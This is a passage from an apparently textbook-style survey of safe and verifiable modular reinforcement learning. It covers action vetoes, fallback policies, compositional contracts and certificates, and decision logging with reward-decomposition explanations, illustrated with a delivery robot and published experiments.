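1. The first expert proposes going faster, and the table rejects it.
2. The expert without "faster" proposes holding speed, and the table rejects that too.
3. The expert with neither action chooses between slowing down and changing lanes. Either is allowed.

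Because the experts can choose only among allowed actions, an engineer can find the limits on their behaviour by reading the table, without examining any network. The log can also show which proposals the table blocked.

In normal two-lane traffic the system had no collisions, while a standard network without the table finished only 8.6% of episodes without one. Yan and colleagues then made neighbouring cars cut in suddenly:

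| System, two lanes with cut-ins | Episodes without a collision |
|---|---|
| Standard network, no check | 5.0% |
| One network with a safety check | 38.0% |
| One network with a check and the adapted rules | 87.5% |
| Eleven experts with the adapted rules | 92.9% |

Among other changes, the adapted rules treat a car that straddles two lanes as being in both. These rules account for most of the improvement, and removing them from the full system cut its rate to 37.7%. The layers of experts added much less. A designer with limited time would probably gain more from improving the rules than from training more experts.

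The driving was collision-free only in the normal tests, although the paper's conclusion describes it as collision-free overall. In tests with cut-ins on a multi-lane road, 13.4% of episodes ended in a collision. The gap rule assumes that a car in the next lane stays there until the check can register its move. The tests were also easier than a real highway because the car's top speed was 10 metres per second (36 kilometres an hour) and it got the exact positions of other vehicles from the simulator instead of from sensors.

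### A safety expert that the gate can outweigh

*Risk-Aware Decision-Making for Autonomous Overtaking* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) draws candidate plans from a rule-based safety expert, a learned driving policy, and a third expert that reuses the plans from the previous step. The safety expert follows standard formulas for keeping a distance and changing lanes. A learned gate gives each expert a weight, which determines how many plans it contributes. A learned model of the traffic then predicts the outcome of each plan over 15 steps. The planner discards plans whose predicted risk exceeds a budget and carries out the first action of the best remaining plan.

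The gate learns to favour the rules when the best plans from the previous step disagreed. Its target weight for the safety expert is

(1 − σ) × (the expert's share of the best plans) + σ,

where σ rises towards 1 with the disagreement. If σ is 0.3 and the rules supplied 20% of the best plans, the target is 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.44. But most candidates then still come from the other experts, and the planner may pick one of theirs. The safety expert makes suggestions and has no veto. The risk budget does block plans, but only according to a learned model's predictions, so nobody can derive a firm limit from it.

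Liu and colleagues measured the share of episodes without a collision, in 100 trials at each traffic density:

| Driver | Light traffic | Medium | Heavy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three experts with a gate | 100% | 97.8% | 91.6% |
| Best fully learned method | 91.2% | 85.0% | 78.5% |
| The rules alone | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The safety expert clearly helps. Removing it cut the success rate in medium traffic to 85.4% and raised the average speed from 30.8 to 32.3 metres per second. But the rules alone never crashed, so the full system gave up some safety by mixing them with the other experts. It may have gained speed in return, though the comparison doesn't include a reward for the rules alone. Their perfect score overstates their safety, because the surrounding cars drove by the same formulas, which made those cars unusually easy to handle.

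### What a veto does to learning

An agent that trains with a veto in place may come to rely on the veto. Suppose Deliver drives at full speed towards people and a shield always brakes in time. Deliver loses a second or so per encounter and never has a collision, so training does little to teach it to slow down by itself. If the shield later fails, Deliver is more dangerous than a policy that trained without one.

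The highway system has a similar weakness. According to its published algorithm, each network learns only from steps on which the car carried out that network's action. The first expert therefore gets no training data from proposals that the table rejected, so it can't learn from those rejections to stop making them.

A veto also mixes two policies' actions in the training data. Suppose Deliver outputs "forward", the fallback policy brakes instead and the outcome is good. If the program credits "forward", Deliver learns to drive at people. If it credits braking to Deliver, the update treats braking as a sample of Deliver's behaviour, although Deliver didn't output it. A common correction weights each step by the ratio of the two policies' probabilities for the action. But if the fallback policy always outputs one exact action from a continuous range, it has no probability density to use in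 that ratio.

SafeExplorer simply leaves the fallback's actions out of the policy update and keeps their consequences. It changes the policy in the direction

E[return × Σ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ)],

where the sum covers only the steps on which the agent itself acted. Each ∇ log π is the change in the network that would make that action more likely. Daneshmand and colleagues prove that this gives the correct direction, on average, for improving the return of the agent and its fallback together. The proof requires that the fallback doesn't change during training and always takes over in the same set of states. The complete algorithm adds approximations that the proof doesn't cover.

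Improving the pair doesn't necessarily make the agent self-sufficient, so SafeExplorer has three further features that discourage reliance:

- The agent earns no reward while the fallback acts. At γ = 0.99, a rescue that lasts 50 steps shrinks the value of everything after it to about 61%, and a fall brings a penalty.
- The region in which the agent may act grows during training, so the fallback takes over less often.
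- The agent learns to imitate the fallback's actions, but only from rescues that succeeded.

### Falls with and without the correction

Daneshmand and colleagues tested SafeExplorer on three simulated robots with ten random seeds each. HalfCheetah runs in a flat plane, Ant has four legs, and Go1 is a model of a commercial four-legged robot. The fallback was a separate policy trained to stand upright. These are the average numbers of falls over the whole of training:

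| Method | HalfCheetah | Ant | Go1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, a standard algorithm, with no fallback | 3,899 | 37,600 | 17,458 |
| Fallback, with its actions credited to the agent | 1,298 | 51,987 | 1,753 |
| CPO, which limits average falls, with no fallback | 17 | 838 | 37,364 |
| SafeExplorer | 15 | 866 | 830 |

SafeExplorer had 255, 43 and 21 times fewer falls than PPO and earned at least as much reward. But its fallback policy also fell while learning to stand. If those falls are added to the total for a single training run, the factors drop to 21.3, 2.0 and 2.8. The larger factors are a fair comparison only if the designer already has a fallback policy or will reuse it many times.

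CPO limits the average number of falls, and its results show why such a limit is weaker than a veto. On HalfCheetah and Ant, CPO agents fell about as rarely as SafeExplorer agents but earned less reward. On Go1, the limit was 0.05 falls per episode, but the CPO agent ended up at 0.96 falls per episode.

Ant is the most informative case because its fallback was unreliable, with 8.7% of rescues ending in a fall. Crediting the fallback's actions to the agent led to more falls than having no fallback. SafeExplorer reached the researchers' target reward on all ten seeds, but versions without the selective imitation reached it on at most two, so on Ant the imitation probably mattered more than the corrected update. A fallback can also be too poor to use. On a fourth simulated robot, weak fallbacks caused about three times as many falls as PPO. The researchers advise measuring how often a fallback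 succeeds before task training begins.

The fallback was also switched off after training to test whether the agents relied on it. Without it, the Ant agent still earned more reward than any other version and fell far less often than PPO's agent. The Go1 agent did worse than it had with the fallback, which was still acting on about 5% of steps at the end of training. Designers should run this test on any agent trained with a veto, and keep the fallback if the agent fails.

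### When every action is forbidden

A veto can leave the agent with no allowed action. In the highway table, a short gap in front normally rules out going faster and holding speed, a short gap behind rules out slowing down, and a short gap in the next lane rules out changing lanes. If all of these occur together, every action breaks some rule. The table then allows the car to hold its speed so that it always has an action, which means that an allowed action is not always safe. An auditor should be able to find out who decided that holding speed was the least bad choice, and why.

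In the earlier case of a person beside the dock, two vetoes conflict if one forbids going near the person and the other forbids staying away from the dock when the battery is low. Ranking the vetoes resolves the conflict. If Save-charge chooses only among the actions that Keep-clear allows, at least one action always remains, because the best of those actions for Save-charge is within any tolerance of itself. Rietz and colleagues avoid empty sets this way by retraining the sub-policies in order of priority. If they instead compared actions with each sub-policy's unrestricted best, a sub-policy that prefers left and another that prefers right could together forbid every action.

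An agent can have an allowed action and still make no progress, like the one stuck under the arch. A robot that puts clearance first may wait outside a busy lift all through lunchtime. The designer can limit this harm without giving up strict priority by specifying what the robot does after a long wait, such as moving to a marked spot and calling for help. Stopping in place is a poor default because the robot might be blocking a lift doorway or a fire exit.

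### Hazards outside the rule

A veto protects only against what its rule measures. SafeExplorer's safe region depends on the height and tilt of the robot's body, so a robot that walks upright towards a staircase stays inside the region until it begins to fall. The highway rule measures gaps to four vehicles and doesn't cover pedestrians or objects on the road. Learned values have the same limit. Keep-clear's reward is the same for brushing past someone's coat as for running over their foot.

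The designer can reduce this risk by testing the rule before testing the agent, using scenarios written by people who didn't write the rule. In the highway system, sudden cut-ins exposed a gap that normal traffic had not revealed. Keeping a penalty for collisions in the agent's own reward also helps, because it gives the agent some reason to avoid crashes that the rule doesn't cover. Yan and colleagues do this when the car merges or exits.

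## Verifying the combined system before it is used

A braking shield can guarantee that one rule holds, but the building manager will also want to know how often the robot completes its deliveries. The designer could measure this by running the whole robot many times, but would have to repeat the runs after every change. Alternatively, the designer could test the parts separately and use the results to calculate a bound on how often the whole robot completes its deliveries. This works only if the claims about the parts are compatible.

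### Entry and exit contracts

Neary, Samyal and colleagues (2023), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning Systems via Compositionality*, give each sub-policy what amounts to a contract with four terms:

- The entry conditions are the states in which the part may start.
- The exit conditions are the states it has to reach.
- The time limit is the number of steps it has to get there.
- The minimum probability, p, is how likely it must be to reach an exit state in time, from every entry state.

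An ordinary option has no minimum probability of success.

Suppose the designer splits Deliver into four parts that reach the lift, ride it, reach the recipient's door and hand over the parcel. The first part may stop anywhere within a metre of the lift, but the second can start only from directly in front of the doors. Whether the second part can take over then depends on where exactly the first one stopped. Neary and colleagues rule this out. They call a set of parts composable if, for any two parts i and j,

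all exit states of i are entry states of j, or none of them are.

The designer can fix the mismatch by making the first part stop in a smaller area or by training the second to start from a larger one. With this condition, a program can check for the hand-off problem, which came up in training, before the robot moves.

The contracts define a small high-level model, which is also an MDP. Each of its states is a group of real states in which the same parts can start, except for one extra state that represents failure. Running a part leads to the next group with probability p and to failure with probability 1 − p. The model leaves out what happens inside a part, so a building with thousands of possible robot positions might need only a dozen states.

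The main theorem covers any plan for choosing the next part. If every part keeps its contract, then

probability that the real system reaches the goal ≥ probability that the model reaches it.

The proof follows the hand-offs:

1. The first part starts in one of its entry states, so it succeeds with probability at least p₁.
2. It then stops in one of its exit states, and composability makes each of these an entry state of the second part.
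3. Nobody knows which one it will be. But the second part succeeds with probability at least p₂ from each of them, and therefore also on average.
4. Both parts succeed with probability at least p₁p₂, and the same step extends the result to longer sequences.
5. If the plan can reach the goal by several sequences, their probabilities add up.

The proof doesn't assume that the parts fail independently. The first part can influence where the second one starts, but the second part's contract covers every possible start.

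### What 95% requires of each part

If the four parts of the delivery each succeed 95% of the time, the theorem guarantees only

0.95⁴ ≈ 0.81.

For 95% overall, each part needs the fourth root of 0.95, which is about 0.987.

A tester can support that claim with a series of runs that all succeed. If a part's true success rate were only 0.987, the chance of n successes in a row would be 0.987ⁿ. With the unrounded rate, that chance falls below 5% at n = 234. So 234 runs without a failure show, at 95% confidence, that the part meets its requirement.

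The delivery depends on four such claims. If each has a 5% chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one is wrong can be as high as 20%. To keep the total at 5%, the tester can allow each claim a 1.25% chance of being wrong, which raises the number of runs to 342 per part and 1,368 in all.

Even very good parts often fail this test. A part that succeeds 99.9% of the time has a 71% chance of completing 342 runs without a failure, and the chance that four such parts all do so is only 25%. The tester can allow some failures, as long as they set the rule beforehand. For a single part at 95% confidence, at most one failure in 371 runs is as strong evidence as no failures in 234.

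If there is only one route, testing the complete delivery takes much less work than verifying contracts, because 59 complete runs without a failure are enough to show a 95% success rate. Contracts save work when the same parts appear in many routes. Suppose the robot has two alternative parts for each of the four stages, giving eight parts and 16 routes. Verifying all the routes jointly takes 113 complete runs of each route, or 7,232 runs of individual parts. Verifying the eight contracts takes 396 runs of each part, or 3,168 in total. If the designer later retrains one part, the tester has to repeat 396 short runs instead of retesting the eight routes that use it.

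### Revising a requirement that a part cannot meet

The designer doesn't have to set the requirements by hand. Neary and colleagues use a loop:

1. A program finds the lowest set of requirements under which some plan in the high-level model meets the overall target.
2. The designer trains the part that is furthest below its requirement.
3. Test runs give a new estimate of that part's success rate, and the program won't set its requirement below this estimate.
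4. If the part has used up its training budget, the program also won't set its requirement above the estimate.
5. The loop repeats until a plan meets the target or the program finds that no plan can.

In the last case, the designer can accept a lower target, allow more training or divide the task differently.

In *Verifiable and Compositional Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2022), Neary, Verginis and colleagues first tested the method on a labyrinth that an agent must cross without touching lava, with a probability of at least 0.95. The 2023 paper adds image inputs and the reuse of parts in new labyrinths. The simplest version of the labyrinth has 1,600 states and 12 parts, and each action has a 10% chance of turning into a different one.

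The loop first chose the shortest route, which uses four parts. Two of those parts had requirements of 1.00 after rounding, so the other two each needed the square root of 0.95, or about 0.97. One of them, which had to cross a lava room, reached only 0.88 within its budget of 500,000 training steps. The program then capped that part's requirement at 0.88, and the best plan changed to a detour with five other parts. Each of these needed 0.99, since 0.99⁵ ≈ 0.951. They met that requirement, and the whole system rose above 0.95. The loop had not trained the detour's parts before the plan changed.

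Neary and colleagues also ran the whole system during training, and its measured success rate closely matched the model's prediction. In a version where the agent saw only images of its immediate surroundings, the lava part reached a success rate of 0.94. The model predicted 0.91 for the whole route, four points below the requirement, so the loop again switched to the detour.

Neary and colleagues' method needed fewer than two million training steps in the simplest version of the task, while a single agent trained on the whole task needed about 30 million. In a version with a rolling ball and simulated physics, their method needed 450,000 steps, and a single agent hadn't succeeded after 13 million. They acknowledge that the comparison is unfair, because only their method received the entry and exit conditions.

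The experiment on reuse shows the purpose of contracts more clearly. The researchers built four labyrinths from the same six rooms and trained three parts for the first one. The second needed only one new part. By the fourth, every part the plan needed already existed, so the program could predict that the system would meet the 0.95 target before the system had run in that labyrinth. The delivery robot could benefit in the same way if several floors had the same layout.

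### Why sampled starts are weaker than a guarantee

The theorem requires a minimum success rate from every entry state. In the labyrinth tests, Neary and colleagues ran each part 300 times from randomly chosen entry states and used the overall success rate, which is easier to measure and which they call a rough estimate of the minimum.

Suppose the part that leaves the lift has 1,000 entry states and always fails from one of them, where the robot's wheel catches on the door rail. The part succeeds in 99.9% of random tests and has a 79% chance of passing 234 in a row. But the previous part might usually stop in that position, and the robot would then get stuck on most trips even though both parts had passed their tests.

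Testing every entry state separately would close the gap, but it takes many runs. If one part has 1,000 entry states, the tester needs 773 successful runs from each, or 773,000 in total, to make all 1,000 claims jointly at 95% confidence. The rolling ball has infinitely many entry states, so testing each one is impossible.

An easier way is to start the tests in the states where the previous part actually stops. Step 3 of the proof requires only the average over those states, so these tests can support a claim about one particular sequence, but not about other sequences.

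The loop tests a part again after each round of training, so a part can also pass by luck. Suppose a part needs a success rate of 0.99 but its true rate is stuck at 0.97. It has about a 2% chance of scoring 0.99 or more in 300 runs, and about an 18% chance of doing so at least once in ten such rounds. The designer should therefore test the final parts again with fresh runs and ignore the scores from training.

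### Learning a small model of each room

*Composing Reinforcement Learning Policies, with Formal Guarantees* (Delgrange, Avni and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that needs a known map of rooms and a simulator for each room, but no written description of how the people or obstacles in a room move. For each room and exit, the method trains a policy together with a small model that groups similar situations into a finite number of states. A program can then calculate exactly how well the policy does in the small model and use those values to plan a route.

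The planner has to store which door the robot entered through, because the best exit can depend on it. A proof shows that no other memory is necessary, and that the planning problem grows with the size of the map but not with the size of the rooms.

The result depends on how well the small model matches the simulator. They measure this by a loss L, the average difference between the two sets of probabilities for the next state. It is 0 if the two always agree and 1 if they never overlap. The error in a policy's predicted value is then at most

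L × average episode length / (1 − γ).

About 15,000 sampled steps are enough to estimate L to within 0.01 at 95% confidence. This is a "probably approximately correct" guarantee, meaning the estimate is close to the truth with a stated probability.

Another theorem extends the guarantees from single rooms to the whole map. Because of the hand-off problem, it has to assume that training covers every state the combined system keeps returning to. It also multiplies the rooms' losses by a constant K, which can be very large. In one case that an earlier version of the paper works out, K is the largest ratio between an entry state's probabilities in training and in use, raised to the power of the number of states. With a ratio of 1.1 and 100 states, K is nearly 14,000.

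The researchers tested the method in a grid with moving opponents, where each room has 20 × 20 cells, and in an eight-room map of the video game Doom. They trained only four policies, one for each direction, and reused them unchanged in larger grids and against more opponents. The values in the table are discounted with γ = 0.99, so they are lower than the success rates:

| Test | Success rate | Predicted value | Observed value |
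|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, 9 rooms, 1 life | 55% | 0.138 | 0.075 |
| Grid, 9 rooms, 3 lives | 70% | 0.434 | 0.010 |
| Grid, 25 rooms, 5 lives | 57% | 0.346 | 0.008 |
| Grid, 49 rooms, 7 lives | 3% | 0.004 | 0.000006 |
| Doom, 8 opponents | 89% | 0.242 | 0.234 |
| Doom, 14 opponents | 78% | 0.165 | 0.167 |
| Doom, 20 opponents | 39% | 0.087 | 0.069 |

The predictions for Doom are good. Delgrange and colleagues also call the grid predictions consistent with the observations, because they lie between the observed value and the undiscounted success rate. That seems generous, since the second prediction is more than 40 times the observed value.

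The theorem doesn't explain the good predictions either. The lowest measured loss was 0.32, so even for single-step episodes the formula allows an error of 0.32 / 0.01 = 32, while all values lie between 0 and 1. The proof shows that the predictions become exact as the loss approaches zero, but at the losses in these experiments it sets no useful limit on the error, so a designer would have to rely on the tests.

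### Certificates

Rare accidents are hard to rule out by testing. Suppose the building manager accepts one contact with a person per 1,000 trips. With four parts per trip, each part may cause one contact per 4,000 runs, and a tester needs about 12,000 runs without a contact to show that a single part meets this limit. A certificate replaces these runs with a proof that covers every state.

Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Policy Learning in Stochastic Control Systems with Formal Guarantees*, train each policy together with a certificate called a reach-avoid supermartingale. This is a function that gives every state a number that is never negative. To prove a 95% chance of reaching a goal without entering a hazard, the function can satisfy three conditions:

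- Its value is at most 1 in every starting state.
- Its value is at least 20 in every hazard.
- Until the agent reaches the goal or a hazard, each step lowers the value by at least some fixed amount on average.

A value that starts at 1, is never negative and tends to fall has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. It also can't keep falling forever, so the agent must eventually reach the goal or a hazard. The agent therefore reaches the goal safely with probability at least 0.95.

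The method turns a written specification into a graph of subtasks, trains a policy and a certificate for each one, and combines them into a policy and a guarantee for the whole task. Žikelić and colleagues also derive a tighter bound on the probability of success from each certificate, which matters because underestimates compound when the parts are combined. If five parts run in sequence and each succeeds 99.5% of the time, but their certificates prove only 98%, the guarantee for the sequence is 90% instead of 97.5%.

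These certificates require much more knowledge than tests do. Delgrange and colleagues point out that the certificate method assumes known transition probabilities, whereas their own needs only a simulator. The certificate method also works only for policies that always take the same action in the same state. And a program has to check the third condition everywhere. If it divided each variable into 100 intervals, a robot with two coordinates and two speeds would have 100 million cells, and adding one person's position would raise that to a trillion. Certificates therefore suit small parts with well-understood physics, such as docking, better than they suit a crowded lobby.

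### Contracts between parts that run together

Neary and colleagues' contracts are for parts that run one after another. The robot also has parts that run at the same time, such as its sensors, shield and brakes. Engineers often describe these with assume-guarantee contracts, which specify the result a component must deliver as long as certain assumptions hold. The *ScenicProver* framework (2025) uses such contracts to verify systems with learned parts.

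Suppose the sensors detect a person in time in at least 99.9% of encounters, provided the lights are on. Suppose also that, after a timely detection, the brakes stop the robot in time in at least 99.95% of encounters, provided the floor is dry and nobody approaches faster than 1.5 metres per second. The two failure rates add up to at most 0.15%, whether or not the failures are related. So the robot stops before anyone can touch it in at least 99.85% of encounters that meet all three assumptions. If 2% of encounters don't meet them, the guarantee for all encounters falls to 97.85%, a larger reduction than the two components' failures cause together.

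Each claim can rest on a different kind of evidence. The designer might calculate the braking distance, test the sensors and base the speed limit on measurements of how people walk. The combined claim is no more reliable than the least reliable evidence behind it.

### Several objectives at once

A high-level model can check several objectives together. Suppose the robot must deliver at least 95% of its parcels in time and make at least 95% of its trips without touching anyone, and the contracts give these limits for two routes:

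| Route | Delivered in time | No contact |
|---|---|---|
| Lift | 0.99 | 0.93 |
| Ramp | 0.92 | 0.99 |

Neither route meets both requirements. If the robot takes the lift on a fraction x of its trips, the requirements become

0.92 + 0.07x ≥ 0.95 and 0.99 − 0.06x ≥ 0.95,

and every x between about 0.43 and 0.67 satisfies both. Multi-objective model checking does this for larger models. Its unknowns are the expected numbers of times that the plan uses each part in each state. When the parts' success rates are fixed, each requirement is a linear inequality in those numbers, so a standard program can find a plan that meets all the requirements or prove that none exists. Neary and colleagues use the same unknowns, though with a single requirement.

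Like any mixture, this plan meets the limits only on average, and every trip by lift has a 7% risk of contact. Even when the plan meets each requirement separately, fewer than 95% of trips may meet both. At x = 0.5, the robot delivers in time on 95.5% of trips and avoids contact on 96%, so the share that do both could be as low as 91.5%. If the manager wants both on the same trip, the designer has to define success as arriving in time without contact and verify that single event.

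All three methods with learned policies verify whether the agent reaches a goal and avoids hazards on the way. Each part either succeeds or fails, so their success probabilities multiply along a sequence, and the exit states of one part can be the entry states of the next. Many other rules fit this form if the state includes enough memory. For example, "dock after every delivery" becomes a goal once the state records whether the robot has docked since its last delivery.

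Totals such as energy fit less easily because their amounts add up and vary between runs, but the designer can write them into the contracts as limits. If a part may start only with at least 30% charge and must finish with at least 25%, a run that uses too much energy counts as a failure. The limit is firm, so the designer can't use it to trade a little charge for a faster delivery. Delgrange and colleagues leave such trade-offs between the parts' objectives to future work.

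### What invalidates a proof

A proof about a model applies to the robot only as far as the model is accurate. Neary and colleagues assume, for example, that some mechanism stops each part when it reaches an exit state. A real robot has to infer from its sensors that it has reached one. If it wrongly concludes that it is inside the lift, the next part starts outside its entry conditions, and that part's contract doesn't apply. The designer should include such errors in the tests or give the exit-state detector its own contract.

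Changes in the building can also make a correct proof out of date. New carpet may lengthen the braking distance, and a new tenant may fill the corridor at times when it used to be empty. Reuse worked in the labyrinths because the rooms were identical. Two floors with the same plan but different numbers of people are different environments, so success rates from one don't apply to the other.

A retrained part needs new tests. The other parts' contracts remain valid if the retrained part keeps the same entry conditions, exit conditions and time limit, it still reaches its minimum probability, and the other contracts cover all their entry states. If the parts that follow it were tested only from the states where the old part usually stopped, they need new tests too.

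Smaller interventions than retraining can also break a policy's guarantees. Delgrange and colleagues warn that a shield may do this by interfering with the policy. A policy that reaches the door in 99% of runs on its own may miss its time limit far more often when the shield keeps stopping it, so the tester has to run it with the shield on. An interrupted policy also stops outside its exit states, so the designer has to include interruption as a separate outcome in the high-level model.

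Contracts for a sequence don't apply when the controller adds up Q-values or blends actions. No sub-policy then has sole control of the robot from entry to exit, so a sub-policy's success rate when run alone doesn't establish how the mixture will perform. The designer has to verify the combined policy as a single unit, and do so again whenever a weight or sub-policy changes.

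## Recording and explaining which part decided

Suppose the delivery robot has passed its tests, but one afternoon it stands in a lift doorway for 40 seconds while a queue forms behind it. The building manager wants to know which part of the robot caused this and why. Nobody can work that out from the movement alone, so the robot has to record its decisions as it makes them.

### What a record should hold

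| Entry | What an auditor uses it for |
|---|---|
| The state as the controller received it | Rerunning the decision, and checking what the sensors missed |
| The active sub-policy, or the weight of each one | Identifying which part acted |
| Each part's value for the chosen action and its main alternatives | Explaining the choice and seeing how close it was |
| Why the last option stopped | Telling a finished option from an interruption or a time limit |
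| Any veto, with the proposed action and its replacement | Separating the agent's choice from the shield's |
| Random draws | Repeating choices that involved chance |
| The version of every component | Rerunning the right networks, rules and weights |

If the sensors missed a person, the recorded state omits that person and the decision looks sensible. The designer also needs some raw camera footage, at least from the minutes around an incident. The program should write each log entry before the robot moves, so that a crash doesn't erase the decision that led to it.

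The numbers themselves take little space. At 200 four-byte numbers per decision, the 288,000 decisions of an eight-hour day take up about 230 megabytes.

The rule that combines the parts limits what the record can show:

| Way of combining | What the record can show | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule | The line that applied and the readings that triggered it | Why the active sub-policy moved as it did |
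| Learned selector | The active sub-policy and every candidate's score | Why the scores came out that way |
| Mixture policy | The draw at the start of the episode | Why the drawn policy chose each action |
| Sum of Q-values | How much each objective added to each action's total | A single responsible part, since there may be none |
| Blended actions | Each part's proposed action and its weight | What each objective stood to gain or lose |
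| Successor features | A forecast for every objective under every stored policy | Why a learned controller chose its weights |
| Ranking or veto | The actions that each objective or rule removed | Whether those actions would really have done harm |

Explanations of a controller's decisions leave out the least when the controller is made of readable rules. *Interpretable Reinforcement Learning with Multilevel Subgoal Discovery* (Demin and Ponomaryov, 2022) describes an agent for grid worlds that learns rules such as "if an item is on the right and the agent turns right, the item will be in front". The agent chains the rules into policies for subgoals and ranks each policy by multiplying the rules' estimated probabilities, so a chain of three rules that each hold 90% of the time gets about 0.73. At each step, it takes the lowest subgoal it hasn't yet achieved and follows one of the highest-ranked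 policies that apply. If none applies, it moves at random.

A log of the subgoal, the policy and its rank would fully explain why the controller made a move. But the method works only when a short list of yes-or-no statements can describe the situation, which is easy for a battery level but hard for a crowded lobby.

### Explaining a choice by its reward components

When the record holds a value for each objective, an auditor can compare two actions objective by objective. Suppose the robot has to choose between going and waiting:

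| Action | Delivery | Clearance | Charge | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go | +6 | −2 | −1 | 3 |
| Wait | +2 | 0 | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| Difference | +4 | −2 | −0.5 | 1.5 |

Going scores 1.5 higher than waiting overall. Delivery is the only objective on which going scores higher, and without delivery, waiting would score 2.5 higher, so delivery decided the choice.

Juozapaitis and colleagues call the bottom row a reward difference explanation. With ten or more objectives, such a row becomes hard to read, so they also define a shorter version, the minimal sufficient explanation:

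1. Add up the disadvantages of the chosen action. Here they come to 2.5.
2. Take its advantages, largest first, until their sum exceeds that number. Delivery is enough by itself, with 4.
3. Subtract the smallest of the selected advantages from their sum. Here that leaves 0.
4. Take the disadvantages, largest first, until their sum exceeds the result of step 3. Clearance is enough, with 2.

The short explanation is that the robot went because of delivery and despite clearance. It leaves out charge. The last two steps show why every selected advantage was necessary. If the 4 points came from two parcels worth 2 each, neither parcel alone would outweigh 2.5, so the explanation would include both. Step 3 would then leave 2, and the explanation would need both clearance and charge to exceed it.

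A component's value doesn't show when the agent expects the reward. With γ = 0.99 and 10 points for a hand-over, a delivery value of 4 could mean a 40% chance of an immediate hand-over or a certain hand-over about nine seconds later. *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators* (2024) splits a Q-value into the reward expected at each future step, which would distinguish these cases. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* (2025) combines this split with the split by objective, giving a forecast for each objective at each step.

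Juozapaitis and colleagues used their explanations to find faults in their own agents. One agent had to land a simulated spacecraft, gaining 100 points for landing and losing 100 for crashing. It also received shaping rewards, extra points that guide learning, for behavior such as slowing down. The agent landed reliably, so a count of successful landings would not have revealed a fault. But the explanations showed that even close to the ground, the shaping rewards for speed and distance determined its choices, while the rewards for landing and crashing hardly mattered.

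In another version of the agent, some components that could only be penalties had large positive values. The researchers traced these to the optimiser, the program that adjusts the network. It had produced small errors early in training, and later updates amplified them. The researchers also found that the overestimated values described earlier made an agent in a grid world keep driving into a wall beside the treasure it was supposed to collect.

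### What people learn from the explanations

That work had no user study, so it shows only that the explanations helped the people who had built the agents. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019) describes a study of 124 people with no training in AI. They watched an agent play a simple strategy game in which it had to attack one of four objects each turn. At each of 14 decisions, they predicted its choice and then saw what it did. One group saw no explanation. The others saw bars showing the value of each of six reward types, saliency maps highlighting which inputs affected those values, or both.

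At the end, the participants described how the agent worked. Only the group that had seen both reward bars and saliency maps did significantly better than the group that had seen neither. When the researchers pooled the groups, people who had seen reward bars scored significantly higher than people who hadn't. The saliency maps had a weaker effect.

No group's predictions improved over the 14 decisions. In three of those decisions, the group with both explanations predicted worst and the group with none predicted best. People with both explanations also ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 for the other three groups combined. The full set of values therefore belongs in the log, and the manager should probably see a short explanation first.

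The bars did help some people find a fault. The agent's values included large penalties for attacking its own side, although the trained agent never did so when it had another option. The penalties were there because its learning algorithm, a form of Sarsa, had estimated values for an agent that still made random moves. Only eight participants noticed the problem, and all eight had seen the bars. Most people who saw the bars missed it, so a designer can't rely on ordinary users to detect such errors.

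Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, asked people to work out what different agents prioritised. After screening, they had 127 participants for a driving game and 159 for Pac-Man. Some participants saw short videos, and others saw still images with reward bars. The researchers selected the moments either at random or because the agent's choice mattered a lot there. Bars improved the answers in both games. Once people had bars, the choice of moments made no significant difference overall. But important moments seemed to add something where the priorities were close, as with a driving agent that earned 8 points for speeding up and 5 for changing lanes:

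| What participants saw | Correct answers about this agent |
|---|---|
| Videos of random moments | 18% |
| Videos of important moments | 26% |
| Bars for random moments | 44% |
| Bars for important moments | 55% |

The margins of error are wide, roughly 10 to 16 percentage points either way. For a Pac-Man agent with similarly close priorities, adding bars to important moments made almost no difference (31% correct answers against 30%). Participants who saw bars also didn't rate their confidence or satisfaction higher than those who saw videos of important moments, so a designer should test what people understand instead of asking whether they like the explanation.

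A further limitation of this study is that Septon and colleagues trained each component as if it alone controlled the agent, the method that Juozapaitis and colleagues had found misleading. Septon and colleagues argue that the bars reflect the agent's true decision-making, which is correct in the sense that the agent added up these numbers to choose its action. But the numbers may be poor forecasts of what happens next. The study couldn't detect this because the researchers asked only about priorities. In Pac-Man, they had also used the agents' Q-values to help determine the correct answers, so anyone who read the bars well would score well even if the forecasts were inaccurate.

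Showing what would have happened if the agent had acted differently fills part of this gap. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes*, Amitai, Septon and Amir (2023) made a simulated car take its second-best action, let it drive on normally for a few steps, and displayed the result beside what it had actually done. In two user studies, people who saw this comparison with reward bars understood the agents' preferences better than people who saw either one alone. The delivery robot's designer could do the same in a simulator and show the manager what would have happened if the robot had left the doorway.

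Understanding an agent may still not be enough to use it well. In the user study for *GANterfactual-RL* (2023), altered game images helped people identify agents' strategies but didn't help them choose the right agent for a task. Participants earned 50% of the available points for understanding, compared with 60% in an earlier study of reward decomposition. Because the scores come from different studies, the gap is weak evidence that reward decomposition works better.

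### Explanations for robots and in words

Reward bars for a robot's individual motor commands would be of little use, because if a gripper moves left and several objects lie to its left, the movement could serve any of them. The system in *A Closer Look at Reward Decomposition for High-Level Robotic Explanations* avoids this by explaining which object the robot picks up. In one simulated task, a robot arm had to pick up cubes, avoid bowls and take the colours in a set order. The agent kept separate values for shape and colour, and made the best possible pick about 91% of the time, compared with 88% for an agent trained on the summed reward, so the separate values didn't reduce performance in that task. For the delivery robot, this suggests explaining the choice of an option or a route, and keeping the record of its ten decisions per second for the auditor.

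The same system passed the values to a language model, which answered questions such as why the robot had preferred one cube to another. The researchers show examples of these answers but did not test them on users. In the studies for *Understanding Your Agent* (2023), participants rated a language model's explanations as no less helpful when they contained invented facts, either because they didn't notice the inventions or because they didn't mind them. A designer who uses a language model this way should show the recorded values beside its text and have a program check every number.

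### How a complete record can mislead

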